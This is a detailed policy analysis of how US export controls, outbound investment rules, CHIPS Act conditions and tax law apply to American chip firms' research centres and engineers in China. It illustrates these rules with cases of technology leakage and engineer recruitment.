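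In 2015 and 2016, engineers left the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory maker, for UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed company in China. One took more than 900 files. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to receiving a stolen trade secret and paid a fine of $60 million. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it, finding that the government had not proved its case. The acquittal came far too late to save Jinhua's production plans, which had stopped soon after BIS put the company on the Entity List in October 2018 and cut off its access to American machines.

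The most serious recent report involves ASML, a Dutch company that is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips onto silicon. ASML has never sold one to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a team including former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government hoped it would do by 2028.

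No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted over the prototype. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment in California against XTAL, a company its former employees had set up in Silicon Valley, but XTAL was already bankrupt. If the Reuters account is accurate, the prototype is a more worrying leak than any of the GPU start-ups, because China already had companies that could design AI chips but no one who could make this machine.

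### Recruiting in Taiwan under other names

Of these manufacturing cases, only the one at SK Hynix's Shanghai office started at a foreign firm's site in China. Chinese companies can also recruit engineers where they already live.

SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion* summarises researcher Chiang Min-yen's year-long investigation into how Bitmain, a Beijing company known for bitcoin-mining chips, gained access to Taiwanese engineers' expertise. Bitmain set up a local company, IC Link, which recruited so aggressively that MediaTek, Taiwan's largest chip designer, issued warnings about it. Bitmain also had a less direct arrangement, in which a Beijing company worked with a Taiwanese company, WiseCore Tech. This allowed the Chinese side to use Taiwanese engineers' expertise remotely and place orders with TSMC. Chiang calls the whole approach "remote poaching".

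According to Chiang, these arrangements helped Bitmain and its affiliate Sophgo keep access to advanced chip technology as American and Taiwanese restrictions tightened. Sophgo supplies "smart city" projects in several Chinese provinces and provides AI tools for censoring online content.

Other Chinese companies besides Bitmain have come under suspicion. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced in March 2025 that it was investigating eleven suspected of poaching engineers illegally. It alleged that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to open an office in Taiwan disguised as a foreign investment. Chinese companies need approval to operate or hire in Taiwan, which gives them a reason to hide who owns such offices. The bureau was still investigating, and its announcement was not a finding of guilt.

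An engineer hired in this way can keep the same flat in Hsinchu, where TSMC is based, and may not know at first that the employer is Chinese. Rules about where American firms put their research centres would not affect that job.

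## Which transfers of know-how do US export rules catch?

US export rules cover information as well as hardware, so an American chip firm generally needs a licence to send the design of an advanced AI chip to its own engineers in Shanghai. In late August 2022, before the October controls, the government told Nvidia that it needed licences to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia told investors that the order also covered technology for developing or supporting those chips, and that the company might have to move some operations out of China. On 1 September it reported that the government had authorised the transfers it needed to continue developing the H100.

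US export rules can therefore apply to design work at a centre in China, though the government can choose to permit it. How much know-how falls outside the rules depends on a few legal definitions and several exemptions for people.

### What counts as technology

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the technology needed to develop, produce or use an item can be a drawing, a computer file, a spoken explanation or something a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Development includes every stage before mass production, from design concepts and layouts to testing prototypes. Production includes manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. Most of the chip engineering that Nvidia's Shanghai staff have described is either development or production.

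However, the codes for chip technology cover only information that is "required", meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. For the strongest chips under 3A090, that level is a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit of area is high enough. The detailed design of the arithmetic units, and of the circuits that feed them data, is plausibly "required". A test plan for the circuit that measures the chip's temperature probably isn't, because a much slower chip could use the same circuit. A lot of design work falls between these two cases. Companies classify their own files and can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling when unsure.

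The EAR apply to everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A design file sent from California to Shanghai in 2020 is therefore still subject to US rules. The EAR also cover some foreign-made items that contain controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology or software. But they do not cover information outside their definition of technology, such as an engineer's general professional skill.

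### How a transfer can happen

The regulations distinguish transfers by where they take place and who receives the information:

- An **export** sends or takes something out of the United States. Carrying a file to Shanghai on a laptop counts, just as emailing it does.
- A **reexport** sends it from one foreign country to another, for example from a design centre in India to one in China.
- An **in-country transfer** changes who uses it, or for what, within one foreign country. An engineer in Shanghai who gives an American design to a Chinese competitor makes this kind of transfer.
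- A **deemed export** releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. A **deemed reexport** does the same in a third country, as when someone in India shows an American design to a visiting Chinese engineer.

"Releasing" technology means revealing it by letting someone inspect an item or by telling them about it in speech or writing. Letting a visitor look at a finished chip is not a release if the visitor cannot learn any controlled technology from it. The rules on deemed exports go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in Shanghai who has since become Canadian counts as Canadian, and a Chinese citizen with an American green card does not count as a foreign national.

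These distinctions matter for the laboratory in India where Nvidia's Chinese engineers test some chips, either in person or remotely. Showing an engineer controlled technology in the laboratory is a deemed reexport, which the AI chip rules exempt. But the company needs a licence if the engineer views that technology on a screen in Shanghai, because the company has then sent it to China.

Encryption exempts only some transfers. The EAR do not count sending data as an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, unless a company deliberately stores the data in China. A firm that lets its Shanghai engineers simulate encrypted code on local machines has therefore probably still exported the code. It would face less legal risk if it ran the simulation in California and sent back only results that did not reveal the design.

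### The controls on AI chip technology

The main provision is section 742.6(a)(6), cited here from the government's online text, the eCFR's *Regional stability*, as it stood in June 2026. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the strongest AI chips (3A090) and the technology for developing or producing them (3E001). A parallel code, 4E001, covers technology for developing, producing or using the computers and circuit boards that contain such chips.

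In July 2026, the requirement for the strongest chips applied worldwide on paper, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries, including China, and for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026). This applied wherever those companies operated, so a Chinese chip designer could not avoid the rule by receiving the files at an office in Munich.

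An American firm needs a licence to send an AI chip design to its own engineers in Shanghai, because American ownership does not exempt a centre in China. The licence requirements that BIS added in November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries cover related software and technology as well as chips, according to Morrison Foerster. However, they exempt recipients whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the exporter files reports, so the firm can send the same design to its own engineers in Malaysia without a licence.

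Licences for China are also hard to get. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a presumption of denial for items going to arms-embargoed countries, and the easier treatment that BIS introduced for the H200 in January 2026 does not cover technology. Denial is not automatic, but outsiders usually cannot find out which firms have licences, because an order in BIS's *General Prohibitions* keeps licence applications and related information confidential unless the commerce secretary approves their release.

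This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the rules cover the physical design work that Nvidia's Shanghai team reportedly does on data-centre GPUs. For a chip above the 3A090 thresholds, some of the files needed for this work would probably count as controlled technology. But Nvidia may have a licence, it may send only blocks that don't meet the "required" test, or the team may work only on chips below the thresholds. The reports therefore aren't evidence of a violation.

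### The exclusion for deemed exports

The largest explicit exemption for people is in section 742.6(a)(6)(iv), which removes deemed exports and deemed reexports from all the licence requirements in the three paragraphs before it. Those paragraphs cover AI chips, the computers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory and certain chipmaking machines, along with the software and technology for each.

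| Technical information about | Code | Sent to a centre in Shanghai | Shown to a Chinese national in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3E001 | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Computers and boards containing AI chips | 4E001 | Licence needed | Exempt |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3E001 | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Certain chipmaking machines | 3E992 | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Chips with gate-all-around transistors | 3E905 | Licence needed | Licence needed, unless the person was already employed on 6 September 2024 |

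The exclusion extends to chip design, because 3E001 covers technology for both development and production and the exclusion does not distinguish between them. As far as this section is concerned, a Chinese citizen on a work visa in California may study the complete source code of an Nvidia AI chip, but a colleague in Shanghai needs a licence to open the controlled parts.

The exclusion covers only the licence requirements of that section, and other controls may still apply to the same design. A separate code, 3E002, covers technology for some processor cores with powerful vector arithmetic, and BIS controls it for national security reasons under another section. Whether it applies to a particular GPU depends on the GPU's cores. American technology companies were seeking deemed-export licences for Chinese engineers long before 2022, so a chip firm cannot assume that its Chinese staff in California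 need no licence.

Because of the exclusion, a company that lost its Shanghai office to a ban on research centres could offer its best engineers visas and show them in California what it could not have sent them in China. If they later returned to work for a Chinese firm, taking files with them or explaining a controlled design to their new colleagues would be an export, but their improved skill would not. However, the company could supervise them more closely in California, and investigators and American courts could reach them there.

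BIS knew the exclusion was open to question. When it revised the controls in October 2023, it invited comments on deemed exports by 18 December, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary on the website of the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, has a clear interest in keeping the exclusion, because it has long lobbied for more visas for foreign engineers. Companies also have reason to worry about excessive caution. One commenter on the 2022 rules told BIS that firms unable to follow them would "over-comply" and stop legitimate trade. Such firms could also keep Chinese engineers away from work that needs no licence.

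BIS did not narrow the exclusion for AI chips over the next two and a half years, and in December 2024 it repeated the exclusion in its new controls on high-bandwidth memory. The control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a month later but never enforced, was stricter and exempted only "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters in listed countries.

The exclusion for deemed exports has probably survived the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the exclusion, but neither its official summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change for deemed exports. A company with Chinese engineers in California would still need to check the amended wording before relying on the exclusion.

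### Existing staff and newer transistors

In September 2024, BIS took a different approach to technology for gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs). In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries it. TSMC uses them in its 2-nanometre process, so this control will matter more as AI chips move to that generation.

Here BIS did apply the licence requirement to deemed exports, but it protected people who already had jobs. *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, another summary from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the aim was to avoid disrupting work already under way. The result depends on a person's nationality and start date:

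- A company may keep sharing GAAFET technology with a Chinese national whom it already employed on 6 September 2024. This permission includes future versions of the technology, and the company must report to BIS each year.
- It needs a licence to share the technology with a Chinese national who joined later.
- It generally needs no licence for a foreign national from a country outside the groups of greatest concern, whatever the start date.

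The permission for existing staff covers even someone who started work the day before the rule took effect. But it doesn't cover sending technology to a centre in Shanghai, because that is an ordinary export rather than a deemed one. The same order allows some existing GAAFET work to continue abroad, but only in countries that BIS treats as close partners.

How far this control applies to chip design is less clear. It covers technology for developing or producing integrated circuits that use GAAFETs, which could include the design of an AI chip for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. But it covers only "required" technology, and RTL code, unlike a layout, doesn't specify the type of transistor. The control therefore probably affects layout engineers more than logic designers, and it affects the engineers who develop manufacturing processes most.

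The GAAFET rule shows that BIS can control deemed exports without forcing companies to remove their existing Chinese staff. But it also leaves those employees' knowledge outside the licensing system for as long as they stay. An engineer whom an American firm hired in August 2024 could, in principle, follow several generations of the technology and then leave for a Chinese competitor. BIS would learn from the annual reports that the engineer had access, but not how the engineer later used the knowledge.

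### The general licence for work in China

For about three years, some foreign companies did not need individual licences for certain work in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a temporary general licence in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a standing permission for any company that met its conditions. To limit short-term damage to supply chains, BIS allowed specific manufacturing activities in China for products intended for use elsewhere.

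The later version had two parts. The first, for chipmaking parts and equipment, let companies send certain less restricted items and technology to Chinese suppliers that were developing or producing components at the direction of a firm headquartered in the United States or a close partner country. The second, for AI chips and the technology for them, was open to any company operating in China as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

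Only the second part could have helped a research centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Orders* lists what the recipient could do: "integration, assembly (mounting), inspection, testing, quality assurance, and distribution". These are mostly stages of production. Engineers in Shanghai who tested finished AI chips for American customers might have qualified, but design and layout almost certainly did not, because the list does not mention development. Verification before manufacture is testing in the everyday sense, but it counts as development under the EAR, so a company that relied on the general licence for it would have been taking a risk.

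BIS also barred the use of the licence for chips that a Chinese company was developing or having made. Users had to keep records of the instructions they gave and who received them, which investigators could have checked.

The general licence expired on 31 December 2025 for most AI chips and their technology. BIS had set a later date, the end of 2026, for high-bandwidth memory and the chipmaking items, but by 28 November 2026 the regulations showed only "Reserved" where the whole order had been. BIS has kept a separate exception for manufacturing advanced chips, License Exception ACM, but wrote it for production outside arms-embargoed countries, so it probably doesn't help a centre in Shanghai. A firm that used the general licence for testing there now needs its own licence if it sends anything controlled.

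### Limits on what Americans may do

The rules so far apply to items, which in the EAR include software and information. BIS also restricts what "US persons" may do, even when they use nothing of American origin. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone physically in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. It does not cover a subsidiary registered in Shanghai or its Chinese engineers.

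The broadest of these limits covers weapons and military intelligence. A US person needs a licence for any contract, service or job that they know will support a Chinese military-intelligence organisation. An American manager at a Shanghai centre could break this rule just by giving such an organisation spoken advice without a licence.

Since 12 October 2022, a second limit has required US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of chips at Chinese factories that make the most advanced types. It also covers support involving certain chipmaking machines. Soon afterwards, Naura, a Chinese maker of such machines, reportedly told its American engineers to stop work. In October 2023 BIS exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, unless a Chinese company owns a majority. An American engineer employed by Intel or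 ASML can therefore do some work in China that the same person could not do for Naura.

These limits do little to stop design know-how from leaving a research centre. The 2022 rule is about factories, so it generally does not prevent an American citizen from joining a Chinese start-up to design chips. Most people who leave a Shanghai centre are not US persons anyway. MetaX's founders, for example, have no permanent residence abroad, so the restriction would not have applied to them even if it had existed in 2020 and covered chip design.

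### Published information

The EAR exclude technology and software available to the public without restrictions. The exclusion covers books, open conferences, patents and files on public websites. It therefore covers the public source code of Nvidia's CUTLASS and NCCL libraries, so a former employee may explain anything in that code.

The exclusion also covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A researcher may send a draft to co-authors or journal reviewers before publication. But if a company decides to keep the results secret, controls apply to any part that meets the definition of controlled technology.

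The exclusion for research does not cover controlled technology that someone releases in order to carry out the research, a limit that firms working with Chinese universities could overlook. Suppose a chip firm gives a professor in Shanghai confidential details of an AI chip so that the professor can write a paper on scheduling calculations. The paper may be free of controls, but the details the firm supplied are not.

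The rules exclude published information because controls on it would be almost impossible to enforce and would interfere with ordinary science. But companies decide what to publish for commercial reasons. Nvidia wants programmers everywhere, including in China, to use its libraries, so what it releases reflects its business interests more than any judgement about Chinese capabilities.

### Six events at an imagined centre

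The following cases concern an American company that designs an AI chip above the 3A090 thresholds and employs Chinese engineers in Shanghai. The company has no special licence.

| Event | Licence needed? | Main provision | How a breach might come to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters emails design files to Shanghai | Yes, for files that contain "required" technology | 742.6(a)(6)(iii), code 3E001 | Email and server logs, an audit, or the company reporting itself | Covered |
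| A Chinese national in California reads the files | Not under the AI chip controls; perhaps under 3E002 or 3E905 | 742.6(a)(6)(iv) | Access logs and statements on visa forms, if another code applies | Legal gap, with some doubt about other codes |
| Local staff write original test code | Not to write it; unsettled if they pass it to another company | 734.3, 734.4 and 734.9 | Comparison of the two companies' code | Legal gap for writing it; otherwise unsettled |
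| An engineer resigns and uses general skill | No | Outside the definition of technology | There is no breach to detect | Legal gap |
| The engineer passes on controlled files | Yes | 742.6(a)(6)(iii), as an in-country transfer | Download records, a witness or a lawsuit | Enforcement gap |
| Staff tune a customer's software | Usually not, but it depends on the information, the customer and the computer | 744.6, 744.23 and 744.24 | Contracts, support records and messages | Mostly a legal gap; partly unsettled |

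The email is the clearest case because the sender is in the United States and the company's lawyers have good reason to worry about a penalty. BIS also requires exporters to keep their records for five years, so investigators can reconstruct what happened. The weak point is classification, because a company that wrongly decides a file is not "required" technology will see nothing to report. An investigator would need to understand the chip well enough to spot the mistake.

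An employer that sponsors certain foreign workers for visas, such as the engineer reading files in California, must state on the application whether it needs an export licence to share technology with them. If the AI chip exclusion is the only relevant provision, the employer can truthfully answer that it needs none, and the government learns little about what the engineer will see.

The test code raises the hardest legal questions. Code that engineers write from scratch in Shanghai is not of US origin. But to write useful tests, they need the chip's specification, and they may copy parts of it into the code. For China, foreign technology that draws on controlled American technology generally falls outside the EAR if the American part makes up no more than 25% of its value. The company must file a one-time report before relying on this rule. Valuing a few pages of specification inside a large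 set of tests would be close to guesswork.

The code could come under US rules in other ways. If engineers used certain American technology or software to create it, the foreign direct product rule might apply, depending on how BIS would classify the code. Section 742.6 also covers some AI chip production files made with American software when they leave China, but only if the developer has its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, which excludes an American firm's Shanghai subsidiary. If the staff upload their code to a server in California, that copy is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. Sending it back to Shanghai is an export, even if the recipients wrote the code.

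US export rules clearly cover an engineer who passes controlled files to a new employer, but enforcement is much less certain. The files are still of US origin and the new employer is a new user, so the transfer needs a licence even if both people are Chinese and the files never leave Shanghai. The new employer also breaks the rules if it uses or stores the files knowing how it got them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's general prohibition on knowingly dealing in items after a violation. But the witnesses and computers are in China, where American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to make checks. The American company's download records may be the only evidence they can get.

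The new employer's identity can make the rule stricter. Moore Threads and Biren have been on the Entity List since October 2023, so giving them confidential information of US origin generally requires a licence, even if it does not concern an advanced chip. While BIS's rule on affiliates remains suspended, this requirement does not automatically cover an unlisted, separately incorporated subsidiary. Export rules could therefore allow an engineer who joined such a subsidiary to bring it some documents without the licence needed to give them to its parent, though the old employer could still sue over trade secrets.

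Helping a customer tune its software is usually legal because the advice concerns how to use a chip, and export control code 3E001 covers only development and production. For computers containing AI chips, 4E001 does cover use, but BIS defines "use" as all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Advice on making a model run faster rarely includes the information needed for all six. The export rules probably allowed Nvidia's engineers to help DeepSeek if they gave only this kind of advice, but they probably needed a licence if they explained the chip's internal design in enough detail to help someone build a similar one.

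Other rules could change the answer for particular customers. One limits the support that US persons can give to military intelligence. Another, section 744.23, requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including unpublished technology, if the sender knows that the recipient will use it to build or run a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 million billion 64-bit calculations a second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. A large AI cluster may qualify, and engineers giving routine support could miss this if they know more about its software than its physical size.

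The third is section 744.24, which BIS added in November 2026 for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster note that it covers the chips and their associated software and technology, wherever they are. An engineer in Shanghai who sends controlled software to a data centre in Malaysia on behalf of a Chinese customer may therefore need a licence, even if the chips arrived there lawfully. It is unclear how BIS will apply this to everyday technical support, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

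## Do investment, subsidy and tax rules cover a new research centre?

If an American chip firm opened an office in Shanghai without sending it any controlled files, the export rules would hardly matter. The Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program applies earlier, when the firm commits money or property to the site. It bars new centres for designing advanced AI chips in China, but largely exempts centres that already did such work when it took effect on 2 January 2025. CHIPS Act conditions bind only the companies that accepted the Act's subsidies, and the tax code makes research abroad more expensive without singling out China.

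### Which activities the investment rules cover

President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury set out the detailed rules in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). The rules are based on the idea that American investors bring not only money but also "intangible benefits", such as managerial assistance and access to talent networks. The programme therefore comes closer to addressing know-how than most trade rules do, but it regulates the investment rather than what people learn as a result.

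The rules apply when a US person, defined much as in the export rules, makes certain kinds of investment involving a Chinese person or company engaged in listed activities. A subsidiary registered in Shanghai counts as Chinese for this purpose even if an American firm owns all of it. The investment is illegal if it involves some of the listed activities, and for others the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing it.

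| What the Chinese company does | Effect on the American investor |
|---|---|
| Designs chips that meet the main 3A090 thresholds | Barred |
| Designs any other chip | Must notify |
| Develops chip-design (EDA) software | Barred |
| Develops AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designed only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Barred |
| Develops other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations, or intended for uses such as controlling robots | Must notify |

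Chipmakers objected that the notification rule would cover even old, widely available types of chip. The Treasury kept the rule, saying that it wanted to know about these investments and that American involvement could help China with ordinary chips too.

The rules do not define "design", so the word has its plain English meaning, which the Treasury says includes laying out a system's elements and interfaces. Architecture, logic design and physical layout therefore qualify. Verification is less clear, because an engineer who tests a chip does not plan or lay out any part of it. The rules for some other technologies use the broader word "develop", which expressly includes testing prototypes, but the rules for chips do not use that word.

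### Building a new centre

The rules cover "greenfield" investments, in which a company buys, leases or develops property to set up a new operation. The Treasury's example is buying land in China to build a facility that designs chips. The law firm Covington's alert *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) points out that the rules therefore go well beyond investment and in effect regulate what companies may do in China.

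A firm breaks the rules if it leases a building with the plan of designing AI chips there, even if the centre never opens. To establish what a firm planned, the Treasury can look at its business plans, investor presentations and correspondence with the relevant government. Talks with a city's mayor about a research centre, like those the Financial Times reported in Shanghai, could produce such evidence.

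The rules also cover joint ventures. If AMD formed its partnership with THATIC today, it would probably have to notify the Treasury. The rules would forbid the deal if the venture planned to design an accelerator above the AI chip thresholds.

### The exception for a company's own subsidiaries

An American parent may still send any amount of money to a foreign subsidiary it controls to support work that is not on the list, or to maintain listed work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. It may not use this exception to start a new listed activity.

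One commenter asked the U.S. Department of the Treasury to exempt every transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary. Treasury refused because a company could then use an existing subsidiary to pay for a new line of covered work. Full ownership therefore does not exempt a new AI chip design team from the rules.

The cut-off date favours firms that were already in China. Nvidia's engineers in Shanghai have helped to design GPUs since 2007, so the exception probably protects that work. An American start-up with no design office in China could not lawfully build one to do the same work. The exception also allows spending such as the lease of new space for existing employees that Nvidia described in May 2025.

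### What Congress changed

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025. It includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which wrote into statute the outbound investment programme previously based on a presidential order. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the act did not immediately change the existing rules. The Treasury has 450 days from the signing, until 13 March 2027, to write new ones.

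The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The current rules stay in force in the meantime, and the new ones would not apply retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that investments of $50,000 or less would be exempt, but any research centre would cost more than that.

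For AI, the proposal drops the training thresholds and bars investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the definition covers agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Nvidia, for example, has robotics and autonomous driving teams in China. The AI changes could affect a chip firm's centre more than the proposed chip changes, since the current rules already bar new design work on advanced AI processors.

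The chip rules would also expand. Rhodium Group lists high-bandwidth memory, photonic chips (which use light to carry data) and optical components packaged with processors among the items that would become prohibited. Companies would have to notify the Treasury of investments in the development or production of any other chip, including testing and assembly. Replacing "design" with "development" would probably settle the doubt about verification.

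For existing centres, much depends on how the final rule words the exception for subsidiaries. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), carries over concepts from the current rules where the act allows. If the final exception protects only work begun before January 2025, a robotics team that started in 2026 could lose its American funding, though a late enough cut-off date would let it continue.

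It is also unclear how many investments go unreported to the Treasury. The programme received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year, whereas the Treasury estimated in 2024 that the rules might affect 318 transactions a year. That estimate was deliberately high and included deals that investors would have to abandon, so the gap does not prove that companies are hiding anything. But the Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported. It lists venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individuals among those who have filed, but does not mention chip designers. Since it generally keeps notifications confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether any chip firm has reported a research centre.

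### The conditions on CHIPS Act subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage companies to make chips in the United States. A company that accepts an award may not significantly expand chip manufacturing in China for ten years. This restriction does not affect a research centre, which adds no manufacturing capacity. A separate tax credit for building American chip factories has a similar condition, which also concerns factories.

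Another subsidy condition comes closer to covering a new research centre. A recipient may not knowingly carry out joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or license technology to one, if the technology raises national security concerns. The Commerce Department's 2023 regulations define those technologies partly by reference to the export control list, so they include advanced AI chips. A recipient that breaks the condition may have to repay the whole award.

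The regulations exempt research and licensing that stay entirely within a recipient's own corporate group. Without this exemption, a research centre in China would be almost impossible, because a company organised under Chinese law counts as a foreign entity of concern even if its parent is American. With it, a wholly owned centre may work with headquarters. The exemption no longer applies if the centre starts a joint project on AI chips with a university in Shanghai, or shares confidential designs with a Chinese supplier under licence.

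The subsidy conditions apply to few of the firms at issue. The large manufacturing awards went to companies that build factories, such as Intel, Micron, TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which have other companies make their processors, did not receive them. In August 2025, the government turned Intel's award into a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel said the deal removed the clawback provisions on grant money it had already received, so whether the limit on joint research still binds it depends on the amended contract.

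### How tax law treats research abroad

From the 2025 tax year, an American company can deduct the full cost of its US research from its taxable income in the year it spends the money. It must spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years, starting from the middle of the first year. Congress had made companies spread both kinds from 2022, over 5 years for domestic research and 15 for foreign. In July 2025 it restored the immediate deduction for domestic research only, which increased the tax advantage of doing research at home.

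Suppose a profitable company spends $100 million on research and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21%:

| | Research in the United States | Research abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction in year 1 | $100 million | $3.3 million |
| Tax saved in year 1 | $21 million | $0.7 million |
| Deduction in each of years 2 to 15 | None | $6.7 million |
| Deduction in year 16 | None | $3.3 million |
| Total tax saved | $21 million | $21 million |
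| Value today of the tax saved, at 8% interest | $21 million | $12.5 million |

The company eventually saves the same amount of tax, but the delay costs it the equivalent of $8.5 million today. At 5% interest, the cost would be about $6.1 million. If the company abandons a foreign project, it still cannot deduct the remaining spending early.

Domestic research can also earn a tax credit that research abroad cannot. For a company that has steady annual spending and uses the simplified method, the credit is worth about $5.5 million on $100 million of qualifying costs. This brings the total disadvantage of doing the research abroad to around $14 million.

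That cost is noticeable but not prohibitive. On these figures, research abroad is still cheaper after tax if the same work costs at least 16% less there. The 15-year rule also applies equally to every foreign country, so it gives a company a reason to move work from Shanghai to California but not to Bangalore. That makes it a poor tool for protecting know-how from China in particular.

### Adding 500 engineers in Shanghai

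Suppose an American chip designer that has never received a CHIPS Act award leases two more floors for its wholly owned Shanghai subsidiary and sends the subsidiary money to hire 500 engineers. How the investment rules apply depends mainly on what work the engineers will do and whether the office did that work before.

| Work of the new engineers | Office already did it before 2 January 2025 | New to the office, current rules | New to the office, proposed rules |
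|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design or layout of AI chips above the 3A090 thresholds | Exempt if growth counts as maintaining the work | Barred | Barred |
| Design of less powerful chips | Exempt on the same condition | Must notify | Must notify; barred for some types |
| Verification only | Probably exempt | Unclear | Probably must notify, at least |
| Drivers and software libraries | Untouched | Untouched | Probably untouched |
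| AI that controls cars or robots | Exempt on the same condition | Must notify, or barred if above the highest training threshold | Barred |

Commenters asked the Treasury to exclude cars from its rule on AI for robots. The Treasury declined, though it accepted that the rule might cover some civilian uses, so a company starting work on autonomous driving would be wise to notify it.

The word "maintain" is ambiguous. The company could argue that its engineers will do the same kind of work as before, and that the exception has no limit on value. The Treasury could reply that it kept the exception narrow to avoid disrupting existing operations, and that doubling a design team goes beyond maintaining it. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the rules expressly forbid new activities but set no limit on existing ones. A cautious company would still want the Treasury's view before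 signing the lease.

The rules cover buying, leasing or developing property, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury explains "development" as work such as building out or expanding physical facilities. If the company already had 500 empty desks and paid the salaries through an ordinary service contract with its subsidiary, it might not be making a covered investment. That would be a legal gap, since the staff could learn just as much in existing offices.

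The CHIPS Act conditions do not apply to this company. It still needs export licences for any controlled design files it sends to the new staff. It also pays more tax than if it hired in America for work that counts as research, which includes chip design and software development but not routine customer support. If each engineer costs $100,000 a year including overheads, and all of them do research, the company spends $50 million a year. For each year of hiring, the slower deduction costs it about $4.2 million, and it loses up to $2.8 million in tax credits that the same spending could have earned in America.

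## What would be lost by closing or restricting the centres?

If Washington made American chip firms close their Chinese research centres, the firms would lose thousands of trained engineers and perhaps some influence over Chinese programmers. Those engineers would be looking for work while Chinese competitors are hiring. Milder limits, such as a freeze on hiring or a ban on AI chip work, would harm the firms less, but engineers left with less interesting work might move to the same competitors.

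### What the firms would have to replace

Many of Nvidia's Chinese staff work on products it sells worldwide, and a new recruit could not quickly replace someone who has tested several generations of GPU. Closing the Shanghai office would probably delay products even if Nvidia filled every post elsewhere.

Chinese engineers also generally cost less to employ than Californian ones, although the tax rules cancel part of the saving. Firms can make similar savings in India, so cost is a better argument for doing research abroad than for doing it in China specifically.

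The time difference between California and Shanghai helps with verification, in which engineers repeatedly test for faults and fix them. In summer, someone in Santa Clara who finds a fault at 6 p.m. can pass it to a colleague in Shanghai, where it is 9 a.m. the next day, and may have an answer by morning. But Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia keep the same time as Shanghai, and India is only two and a half hours behind, so a firm could move the team and still work round the clock.

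Knowledge of Chinese customers is harder to move, because it depends on engineers who speak the language and can visit AI companies. But a rule that restricted design work and allowed customer support would preserve much of this knowledge.

### Influence over Chinese programmers

Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving their code to another maker's chips takes work. Jensen Huang has often argued that the United States should want Chinese programmers to build on American technology, because otherwise they will improve a Chinese platform that could later compete with CUDA in other countries.

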